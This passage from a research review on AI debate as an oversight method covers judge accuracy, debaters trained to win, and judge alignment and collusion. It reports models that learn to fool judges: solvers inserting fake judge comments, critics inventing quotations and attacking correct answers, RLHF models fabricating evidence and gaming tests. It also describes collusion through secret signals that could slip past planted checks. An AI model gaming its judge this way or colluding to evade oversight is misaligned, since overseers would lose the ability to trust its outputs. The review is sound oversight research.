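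Jiang and colleagues propose letting the two models cooperate instead. The models look for the point on which their disagreement depends, and either may change its position. This raised the average to 62.1% and helped the weakest judges most, while stronger judges did slightly better with ordinary debate. But the models almost always agreed in the end, and GPT-4o-mini then accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The method helps a weak judge by leaving it almost nothing to decide. It also assumes that the models are sincerely trying to find the truth, when oversight is supposed to establish whether they are.

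In other results, the benefit of debate doesn't simply depend on the size of the gap. In the five pairings studied by Elasky and colleagues, the Qwen3.5-122B debater solved 9 percentage points more problems than its judge, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 50 points more than its judge. Debate raised both judges' scores by 14.0. The gpt-oss pairing also had a 9-point gap, but debate didn't help its judge. The tasks differ, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but they show that a judge can be far worse than the debaters at solving a problem and still benefit from an objection it can check.

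The evidence better fits a different version of the hypothesis. Debate seems to need a critic that is better than the judge at spotting mistakes, and a judge that can check the particular mistake the critic points out. The judge's overall disadvantage in solving the problem matters less. Debate's supporters originally claimed something close to this. But designers can't use a general test of ability to decide how far the judge can safely lag behind, because whether a judge can check an objection depends on the objection. Elasky and colleagues suggest measuring both conditions on a small set of questions with known answers before relying on debate. Designers would then have to assume that the judge does as well on questions that nobody can check.

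### The missing experiment with experts

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested expert or specially trained human judges on AI debates about hard technical questions. Khan and colleagues trained their judges, but on stories that need no specialist knowledge, and the participants in Carro and colleagues' study were not experts in the technologies under debate. This is a serious gap because experts are the most likely judges for the research agent in UK AISI's safety case.

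Researchers could show the same technical debates to laypeople, graduates in a neighbouring field and specialists. This would vary the judge's ability while keeping the debaters the same, as the model experiments do. They could also record whether each judge tested the decisive objection or took somebody's word for it.

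## Whether debaters trained to win learn to fool the judge

Most of the experiments described so far tested debaters that had not learned from the judge's verdicts. When debaters are trained to win those verdicts, the judge's accuracy can fall even if the judge stays the same, because its accuracy depends on the arguments it evaluates.

Suppose 95% of a model's wrong answers contain obvious errors, and the judge approves 20% of those answers. The other 5% contain well-disguised errors, and the judge approves 90% of those. Before training, the judge approves 23.5% of all the wrong answers (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.9). If training teaches the model to disguise every error this well, the judge approves 90% of them. Debate's supporters expect an opponent to expose the disguised errors, but the opponent is also trained on the judge's verdicts and may learn to fool the judge too.

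### People judging a model that has no opponent

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that human judges can get worse in this way when nobody argues the other side. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains models on people's ratings, and is the method debate's inventors wanted to improve on. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about texts from the QuALITY dataset and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer against the text, or ten minutes to check a program, which they could run on their own test cases.

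| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after training | Change in approval of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, model of people's verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Questions, model of people's general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | +14.3 points |

The middle column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, so most of the extra approval did not come from more correct answers.

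After training, the question-answering model invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the few tests evaluators tried. In one example, the trained model's program passed fewer of the official tests than the earlier model's (27% versus 58%), but it was the only one of the two that passed every test the evaluators wrote.

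This study used substitutes for human verdicts as rewards, rather than human verdicts directly. For the questions, the reward came from models that predicted people's judgements. For the programs, it came from passing the two simplest official tests. Rewarding programs for passing simple tests comes close to rewarding the trick that fooled people, although Wen and colleagues chose this reward because their evaluators checked programs in much the same way. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

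Current models can persuade people without any training on the listener's verdicts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In most of them, the persuader tried to change someone's view on a British policy question. The AI systems shifted people's agreement by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a chat about something unrelated. Competitive debaters, including four world champions, shifted it by 8.3 points, and professional canvassers by 6.9. In a separate test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI system raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a canvasser.

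The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from the volume of their writing. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the human debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human message length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The AI systems then did no better than human debaters who had practised against them.

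The psychologist Tom Stafford, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), sees good news in this, because persuasion that works through facts is ultimately constrained by what is true. But Hackenburg's team found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up, so facts constrain a persuader only if someone checks them.

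In a debate, the opponent has a reason to check the other debater's claims and can write just as fast. The persuasion study therefore doesn't show that AI debaters would mislead a human judge. It does suggest that long speeches are risky, because refuting a debater who makes 37 claims may take more text than the judge is willing to read. The 150-word speeches in the study by Khan and colleagues had little room for so many claims. Most of the effect in the persuasion study wore off within five to ten months, but this would not help in training, where the judge gives a verdict straight away.

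### When one advocate is better than the other

Facing an opponent doesn't cancel out a debater's advantage in skill. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested this with 20 model judges and 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The human judges had disagreed in every case. Four models of differing ability wrote arguments for both sides, and the researchers paired the arguments at random. If skill made no difference, each model would win about half the time.

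Suttle and Lillis measure how far a judge departs from this even split as

|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of contests that each of two advocates won, and *n* is the number of contests between them. If one advocate wins 75 out of 100, the result is 0.25. Averaged over all the pairs, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pairings, the range was from 63% to over 90%.

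The averages slightly overstate the effect of skill because the formula uses the win rate of whichever advocate won more often, which can happen by chance. With about 100 contests per pair, that rate would average about 54% even if the judge decided by tossing a coin.

A judge can also get a low score because it can't tell strong arguments from weak ones. This probably explains GPT-5-nano's result. When it did almost no reasoning, it was among the judges least affected by the advocates' skill, but it changed 58% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two sides. It also gave up its initial view 82% of the time after reading a single argument for the opposite one. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only 11% of its verdicts when the order changed, and a one-sided argument rarely changed its view.

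These cases have no agreed right answer, so a win for the better advocate isn't necessarily a mistake. Also, the same model usually argues both sides in debate training, so both sides have the same general skill. But if attacking a solution is easier than defending one, the critic can still win too often.

### Debaters trained on stories

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports the first experiment in which training debaters to win made a judge more accurate. Researchers at New York University trained a small Llama model to debate QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers had first trained on human verdicts from the studies by Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues. This training made the judge's stated confidence more realistic and reduced its tendency to agree with whoever was speaking.

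Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, even though they were rewarded only for the judge's confidence in their side, whether or not it was correct. A consultant trained against the same judge also became more persuasive. The judge sided with it 50% of the time, up from 36%, but became no more accurate.

After training, the debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as before. The consultants quoted less, and nearly all the quotations in their second speeches repeated ones from their first. The researchers then showed the arguments to GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training. Its verdicts ranked the debaters at different stages of training almost exactly as the original judge's had (a correlation of 0.98), but the match was much weaker for the consultants (0.51). The debaters had apparently learned something more general than the consultants,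 who had learned what worked on one particular judge.

Letting the debaters answer each other seems to have helped the judge only a little. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading arguments from two consultants who had not seen each other's work. Having an opponent may matter mainly during training, because empty assertions look weak next to a speech with evidence.

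This was still a mild test of whether debaters can outwit a judge. The Llama model had only 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and was probably a weaker reasoner than the judge, GPT-4-Turbo. Its advantage was access to the story.

### Google DeepMind's mathematics debates

In a 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues put more pressure on the judge by training debaters to win its votes. Alice, the solver, answers a competition-style mathematics problem, and Bob, the critic, argues that her answer is wrong. Each debater's reward is its share of the judge's eight votes, so if Alice wins six, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. One Gemini 2.5 Flash model plays both roles, and the judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The debaters started training slightly below that level and soon passed it. For comparison, the study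 also has a condition in which Alice works alone and the judge votes on her solution.

The researchers measured how well the judge separated right answers from wrong ones with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one who guesses scores about 0. If 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the wrong ones, it scores 0.63. If Alice then learns to get all 70 right answers and 25 wrong ones accepted, her reward rises from 75% to 95%, but the judge's score falls to 0.35.

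When Alice worked alone, her reward kept rising while the judge's score fell, and her accuracy peaked and then declined. She learned to insert fake comments from the judge or from Bob, and about 90% of her solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

With Bob in the game, the judge's score held steady for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

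| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's votes, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's votes after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between training on the judge's votes and training on the true answers, but this is only about two percentage points, from four training runs with a critic and three without. The stability matters more because, on tasks with no answer key, designers can't see when accuracy has peaked and so can't know when to stop a run that gets worse afterwards.

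In early runs with no length limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long ones. Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalising Bob for going over. They think debaters will probably exploit the judge unless something restricts them, but they recognise that a tight limit can prevent an honest critic from explaining a subtle error.

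Even with the limits, Bob didn't become honest. His instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often conceded that a solution was right. Later he rarely did, because he got a higher reward when the judge rejected it. Some of his late critiques were useful and pointed to steps that Alice had skipped, but in others he quibbled about the wording of the problem.

Bob behaved worse when the researchers weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. He invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply restored her accuracy almost to its level with the normal judge, though her replies also relied on capital letters and accusations.

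Another test shows how hard it can be to reward honesty through such a judge. The researchers kept Alice fixed and used the answer key to train Bob in two ways. Bob learned to classify Alice's answers well when he was rewarded for classifying them correctly, but he improved only slowly when he was rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict.

Other results are more favourable to debate. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction and her accuracy returned to about its usual peak. This was a fairly easy test, because solving the problem was probably the simplest way to win. The exploitation happened faster when the judge chose between two solutions without a critic, so comparison alone doesn't explain the benefit of debate.

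It is less clear whether the critic needs training too. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, critics that did not learn alongside Alice worked no better than no critic. But in a small experiment on ten programming questions, researchers imitated training by choosing the best of up to 20 drafts. Adding a critic made the solver more accurate, while choosing the critic's best drafts added little.

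### A critic that misled the judge

Another team ran a similar experiment at about the same time, using MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was usually the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. With this judge, the solver became more accurate than one trained without a critic, though each version was trained only once. But the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

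The critic had learned to call every solution inadequate in strong, emotional language. In the four-turn version, it sometimes agreed with the solution at first and then attacked it in the final speech, when the solver could no longer answer.

The solver can improve even while the critic misleads the judge. Suppose the judge at first accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and the critic later cuts those rates to 20% and 5%. Most right answers now lose, but they win four times as often as wrong ones, so the solver still gains by being right. If the critic cut both rates to zero, the solver could learn nothing from the verdicts.

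The critic's bluffing may also affect the solver. In the DeepMind study, the same network plays both parts, so a model that learns to solve problems as Alice also earns rewards for bluffing as Bob. Kenton and colleagues leave for future work the question of how debate training affects traits such as deception outside the game.

| | Kenton and colleagues | MATH experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty for the debaters | Much left to learn | Could already solve most problems |
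| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or a copy of the debaters' model |
| Longest critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or nearly 600 words |
| Last speaker | Critic, in the main version | Critic |
| Solver's accuracy | Rose and stayed near its peak | Rose |
| Judge's reliability | Much steadier than without a critic | Fell |

Kenton and colleagues mainly point to the difficulty of the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems, and they think this is why the other team had to handicap it by cutting its private reasoning short. Easy problems could plausibly affect the critic too, because when most solutions are right, it seldom has a real error to point out and can usually win only by attacking a correct solution.

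Length is another likely cause of the difference. Before Kenton and colleagues introduced word limits, their critic also dominated the game, so the two experiments agree more than their main results suggest. The MATH team blamed the rules, under which the critic gains nothing from honesty and always speaks last. But speaking order can't explain the difference by itself, because Bob also spoke last in the main DeepMind experiment. Nobody has varied the difficulty, the judge and the length limit separately.

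More careful debate rules may not be enough. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train models in prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to handle obfuscated arguments. They describe misaligned incentives even though they matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

### The judge or the gap

Kenton and colleagues say that exploitation gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the model being trained. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asked whether exploitation depends on this gap or only on the judge's quality. Wang trained two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. Various judges supplied the reward, and there was no critic.

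Wang measured how deeply a model had fooled its judge as

*h* = (*F* − *F*₀) / (1 − *F*₀),

where *F*₀ is the share of wrong answers the judge accepted before training and *F* is the share it accepts later. A judge that goes from accepting 16% of wrong answers to accepting 47% has an *h* of about 0.37.

In the main comparison, the judge with the bigger lead over the model it oversaw was fooled sooner, the opposite of what we would expect if a bigger lead protected the judge for longer. This judge had 3 billion parameters, oversaw the smaller model, and reached an *h* of 0.5 after about 26 training steps. The judge overseeing the larger model had 7 billion parameters and a smaller lead, but took about 90 steps to reach that level. Across all 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training ended up less deeply fooled (a rank correlation of −0.69).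 Size was a poor predictor across model families, since judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up with values of *h* from 0.37 to 0.85.

Simple errors were enough to fool the judge. In one solution, the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it. Judges in this study had to answer yes or no without showing any working, which probably made them miss such errors more often.

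Wang acknowledges that twelve pairings are too few to separate the effect of the judge's quality from the effect of the gap in ability between judge and debaters. The judge was smaller than the model it oversaw in only one pairing, and those two models solved the problems about equally well. The study therefore provides little evidence about judges who are much less able than the debaters. It does give designers a reason to test the judge they plan to use instead of assuming that any judge close to the debaters in ability will be hard to fool.

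### Training on human verdicts

No study appears to have trained debaters at length on the verdicts of human judges. The judges were models in the earlier debate-training experiments that Kenton and colleagues review. The New York University experiment came closest, because its judge was a model trained on human verdicts, but only models judged the resulting debaters.

The time human judging takes is an obstacle to using it in training. The MATH experiment used 512 debates in each training step, so a run of 100 steps required about 51,000. People would need about 7,700 hours to judge them all at nine minutes per verdict, roughly the pace of the judges in the study by Khan and colleagues.

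Researchers could run a test that takes much less human time by training debaters against a model judge and then showing people debates from the beginning and end of training, as Wen and colleagues did for models without an opponent. Five hundred verdicts would take about 75 hours. The test would show whether tricks that work on a model judge also work on people, but not which human weaknesses debaters would find if they were trained on people's verdicts.

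## What it means for the judge to be aligned

Most of the experiments described so far test whether judges can tell which debater is right, and assume that they want to. Suppose two debaters argue about whether a company should release a new drug, and the judge realises that the drug will kill some patients. A judge without *good faith*, meaning the will to report the true answer, might approve it anyway because that ends the session sooner. A judge with bad values might sincerely think the release is right because those patients don't matter much. A judge without *independence*, meaning freedom from outside pressure or reward, might approve it because the company fires anyone who doesn't. Replacing the judge could help in the first two cases, but in the third the company could threaten the replacement too.

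### The price of a false verdict

Suppose a judge who cares only about money is 80% sure that the drug is unsafe and earns £100 for a correct verdict. Calling the drug unsafe earns £80 on average and calling it safe earns £20, so the company would have to pay more than £60 to change the verdict. Researchers can pay for correct verdicts because they know the right answers. Nobody can do this on the uncheckable questions that debate is meant for, so even a tiny bribe would sway this judge.

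Designers could hide some questions with known answers among the real ones. If one debate in ten is a test and the judge can't tell which, an honest verdict is worth £6 more on average than a dishonest one, and very small bribes stop working. But the judge can often tell which debates are real. A debate about the company's newest drug is unlikely to be a test, because nobody knows the answer yet.

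A control built into an AI system's own decision-making is useful only if its designers have got it right, and they need oversight to find out whether they have. They need it even if people are easier to manipulate than such a control, as a reader of a post by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues on human oversight of AI objected.

OpenAI's 2019 trials offer some evidence on good faith. Online workers tended to rush, and the team switched to more motivated judges. There is almost no evidence on independence, because none of the experiments with human judges described earlier rewarded judges for a wrong verdict. If a judge were bribed, it is hard to see how a second debater would help much by pointing out the bribe, since the judge would already know about it.

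### Could a psychopath judge a debate?

*Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms*, a forum essay, argues that any plan with human overseers assumes something about human minds makes them trustworthy. The essay identifies this as prosocial or moral thinking, which leads people to care about and cooperate with others. As evidence, it suggests that most of us would be uncomfortable letting psychopaths judge debates.

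One reader replied that this depends on the question, and gave three examples:

| Question for the judge | Would the reader accept a psychopath? | What the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| Would this plan produce a diamond in a particular room? | Probably | Good faith |
| Would this plan kill many people? | No, if the judge knows that a moral decision depends on the answer | Good faith, even when the judge wants a particular decision |
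| Would this plan be good for humanity? | No | Good faith and good values |

The diamond question has the same right answer whatever the judge cares about. Whether a plan is good for humanity depends on what is good, so a judge with bad values can answer sincerely and still be wrong. The question about deaths falls between these two because its answer is a fact, but the judge knows how other people will act on the verdict. The reader expected a psychopath to favour whichever verdict led to their preferred outcome, even if told to consider only the debate.

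Kind judges can distort factual verdicts too. Suppose a judge thinks wrongly clearing a deadly plan is nine times as bad as wrongly condemning a harmless one. If the judge votes to minimize expected harm, they will call the plan deadly whenever they think there is more than a 10% chance that it is. At 20%, that verdict is probably false and probably rewards the wrong debater. Asking for a probability instead would let the judge say 20% and leave the decision to someone else, but a judge who distrusts that person may exaggerate the number.

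Breaking a moral question into factual ones therefore reduces the need for good values but doesn't remove it. It is also hard to do, because values are mixed up with facts about the world, as *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) points out. A rule about gender, for example, relies on a system that can recognise gender, and several commercial classifiers misclassified 1% of white men but up to 34% of black women.

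Other readers disputed the essay's description of the trustworthy overseer as "neurotypical". One said psychopathy is hard to test for and is only one of many reasons to distrust someone. Another thought integrity mattered more than prosocial instinct. This reader imagined a self-aware psychopath who takes extreme care not to reason in a self-serving way, but wasn't sure such people exist. Such a psychopath might judge the diamond question well. The discussion relied on intuition, and nobody cited an experiment in which judges with different moral dispositions decided debates.

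A third reader asked how supporters of human oversight would choose the humans. They might hold a lottery, train an average person a little, or appoint a committee of academics.

### Finding better judges

Irving and Askell had already considered this problem, and they think of debate as an amplifier. A judge who has an ethical bias but will correct it when a debater points it out could give unbiased verdicts. But if the judge enjoys hearing the bias confirmed, they would reward debaters for confirming it, and the debates would become more biased than the judge was at the start. The outcome depends on the judge's willingness to change, so researchers would have to measure that as well as the bias.

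Irving and Askell propose a test that builds on an experiment in which researchers answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, some under white-sounding names and others under African American-sounding ones. Employers' responses depended on the name even when the résumés were otherwise identical. In the proposed test, two debaters would argue about whether to call an applicant back. An argument based on the name might sound so obviously racist that at least some judges would decide not to discriminate.

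This test needs no answer key. Nobody knows whether the employer should hire a given applicant, but most people agree that the name shouldn't matter, so researchers can swap the names and see whether the verdict changes. Passing the test wouldn't prove that a judge has good values, since a judge who rejects everyone would also pass. Unlike the original employers, participants would also know they were in an experiment. A trained debater could avoid mentioning race and say the applicant wouldn't suit the team. Irving and Askell warn that AI systems could learn to use coded racial language because it persuades people. None of the debate experiments described earlier included a test like this.

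Irving and Askell hope that researchers could find, train or assemble "superjudges", drawing on the example of Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project. The project found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. Practice improved their forecasts, and even brief training in probability still helped forecasters a year or two later.

The comparison with forecasters is weakest for moral questions, because no later event shows whether a moral verdict was right. Irving and Askell suggest comparing judges with one another, with experts, or with people who have had more time to think. Researchers would still need questions with known answers to test whether choosing judges this way works, and the method could bias which judges they choose. Khan and colleagues used a version of it when they kept workers who tended to agree with the other judges.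 Agreement is a reasonable sign of accuracy when the question is what happens in a story, but when the question is about abortion, it may only show that the judges have similar politics.

Designers may also need so many judges that they can't be very selective. Irving and Askell can't rule out needing tens of thousands of people for tens of millions of short interactions. If 10,000 people shared ten million debates, each would judge 1,000, which would take 150 hours at nine minutes per debate.

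### When careful judges disagree

Irving and Askell suggest defining the right answer to a question about values as the one a person would give with all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think, and help in avoiding their biases. Philosophers call this state *reflective equilibrium*. Debate is meant to approximate it by showing the judge the best arguments on each side. But Irving and Askell are unsure whether this state is well defined for real people, and they expect people and cultures to keep disagreeing even if they reach it. If so, no amount of selection or training will make all good judges agree.

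*AI alignment is a human problem*, a 2026 paper from UK AISI and its collaborators (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal et al.), names five bottlenecks in human supervision. It lists "plural and contested values" separately from biased judgement, limited attention, limited expertise, and difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise.

The separation matters because a remedy for mistakes may not settle a disagreement about values. For example, a larger jury cancels out independent mistakes when there is a right answer, but if jurors want different things, the vote only shows how many want each.

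Training can make a debate system always give the answer that only a modest majority of judges prefer. Suppose 60% of judges think a hospital should treat as many patients as possible, and 40% think it should treat the sickest first. A debater defending the majority's answer wins 60% of the time, so training pushes both debaters towards that answer. The trained system then gives that answer every time, even though 40% of judges disagree with it.

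With three possible answers, there may be no winning answer at all.

| Judge | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Most patients | Sickest first | Youngest first |
| Ben | Sickest first | Youngest first | Most patients |
| Chloe | Youngest first | Most patients | Sickest first |

These judges vote two to one for "most patients" over "sickest first", for "sickest first" over "youngest first", and for "youngest first" over "most patients". Each judge is consistent and sincere, but a debater who answers second can always beat the first answer. If both debaters answer at once, their best strategy is to pick at random. This is a well-known voting paradox, and better arguments don't remove it unless they change what a judge wants.

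UK AISI's list of open research problems includes how to weight different people's responses. Irving and Askell suggest that an AI system should notice when a question depends on a disagreement, then either choose an action that is reasonable on every view or hand the question back to people. They think doing nothing is usually a safe fallback, though not for a driver whose brakes have failed. A hospital with one free bed is in a similar position, because waiting also decides who gets treatment.

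*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) recommends aligning each AI system with standards that all its stakeholders negotiate to suit its social role. A debate judge could then ask whether an answer meets the agreed standards, which is closer to a factual question and so depends less on the judge's own values. But someone has to write the standards, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) objects that written principles only shift the alignment problem to the specification. The usual definition of alignment doesn't help. As *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out, it doesn't specify whose values should count.

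Judging debates may also change the judge's values. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, ask how interacting with AI systems changes what people value. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes one way this could happen. Even if the verdict is right and every statement is accurate, the debaters can influence the judge's later decisions through what else they choose to say and how they frame it. A judge who reads a thousand debates might gradually adopt the debaters' way of seeing things, and checking the accuracy of each verdict would not reveal this.

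Experiments provide very little evidence on any of this, because they mostly avoid questions about values. Even the "controversial" claims that Rahman and colleagues used were factual, and so were Carro and colleagues' questions about technology. UK AISI's safety case also leaves out value judgements.

One exception is *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), which used subjective and moral questions, where a debater lies by defending a view it doesn't hold. Models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. This is encouraging for honesty but less so for values, because a judge who rewards the more persuasive side would tend to reinforce the model's existing moral beliefs, good or bad. The study focused on the debaters' beliefs, so it provides little evidence about what makes a good judge of moral questions.

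### Using the previous model as the judge

A person who judges debates about AI safety probably wants to know the truth, but designers can't assume the same of an AI judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, keeps people involved to uphold their values, and lets them delegate more as their trust in the AI grows. The main danger it identifies in AI judges is collusion, in which a misaligned judge deliberately ignores bad behaviour by the model it oversees.

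The "natural approach" in DeepMind's plan is *bootstrapping*, or using the previous generation of AI "that has already been aligned" to judge the next one. Such a judge should try its best instead of colluding. DeepMind acknowledges that this works only to the extent that developers have prevented misalignment. Bootstrapping isn't guaranteed to work for the plan's second line of defence, which has to limit the harm if a model is misaligned anyway.

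DeepMind therefore suggests that developers use judges that aren't capable of colluding, or test more capable ones by planting examples of bad behaviour among real examples. Testing is promising because collusion only works if the judge reliably ignores the behaviour. Reporting it even half the time is probably enough to train the other model out of it.

Suppose developers plant 100 examples that an honest judge would always report. A judge that randomly fails to report 5% of such examples will miss at least one in 99.4% of these tests. But if the judge colludes only when it sees a secret signal that appears in one example out of 10,000, the test has about a 1% chance of including the signal. DeepMind thinks two models would find it hard to agree on such a signal, and suggests rewording the outputs and removing irrelevant details before the judge sees them.

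A reader on the Alignment Forum objected to bootstrapping. One of the plan's authors had agreed that debate assumes a judge who wants to find the truth, and didn't think this was a terrible assumption. The reader accepted the assumption for people but called it "a wild assumption" for AI. The reader argued that no current model is fully aligned and none will be soon, so each new model would be at most as well aligned as its predecessor, and probably less.

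The author replied that it could go either way. A more powerful model can be better at finding the situations in which it would misbehave, and developers can then train its successor on a wider variety of them.

A simple model shows what the two disagree about. Let *f* be the share of situations in which a model misbehaves. If its successor inherits a fraction *r* of these flaws and adds new ones in a share *a* of situations, the successor's share is

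*rf* + *a*.

Suppose the first model misbehaves in 4% of situations and each generation adds 1 percentage point. If every flaw carries over to the next generation (*r* = 1), the share reaches 14% after ten generations. If half of the flaws carry over (*r* = 0.5), the share falls and settles at 2%. The reader expected *r* to be close to 1, while the author saw reasons it could be lower. Neither offered a measurement, and the discussion moved on to whether training on human feedback works even now.

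The fraction probably differs between kinds of flaw. A model that has good values but misbehaves on unusual requests can search for such requests and help train its successor to handle them. A model with mistaken values has no reason to look for the mistake. It would approve of a successor that shared the mistake and might penalise one that didn't. Bootstrapping therefore seems better suited to correcting lapses than mistaken values. The earlier model will usually also be less capable than the one it judges, which brings back the problems of weak judges.

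Researchers disagree about how well aligned today's models are. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because current strategies seemed likely to be enough. David Dalrymple's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction fell from 40–50% to 5–8%. Dalrymple works at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The article argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. In their workshop paper on cognitive science, Voudouris and colleagues call current systems' alignment fragile and shallow. They cite models that tell users what they want to hear, and experiments in which training a model on insecure code made it misbehave in many unrelated ways.

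Better tests may narrow this disagreement, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can measure alignment directly. Researchers have to infer whether a model is aligned from indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty and probes of its internal workings. Before a developer can use an "already aligned" model as a judge, people have to make that inference about the first model in the chain without an aligned AI judge's help.
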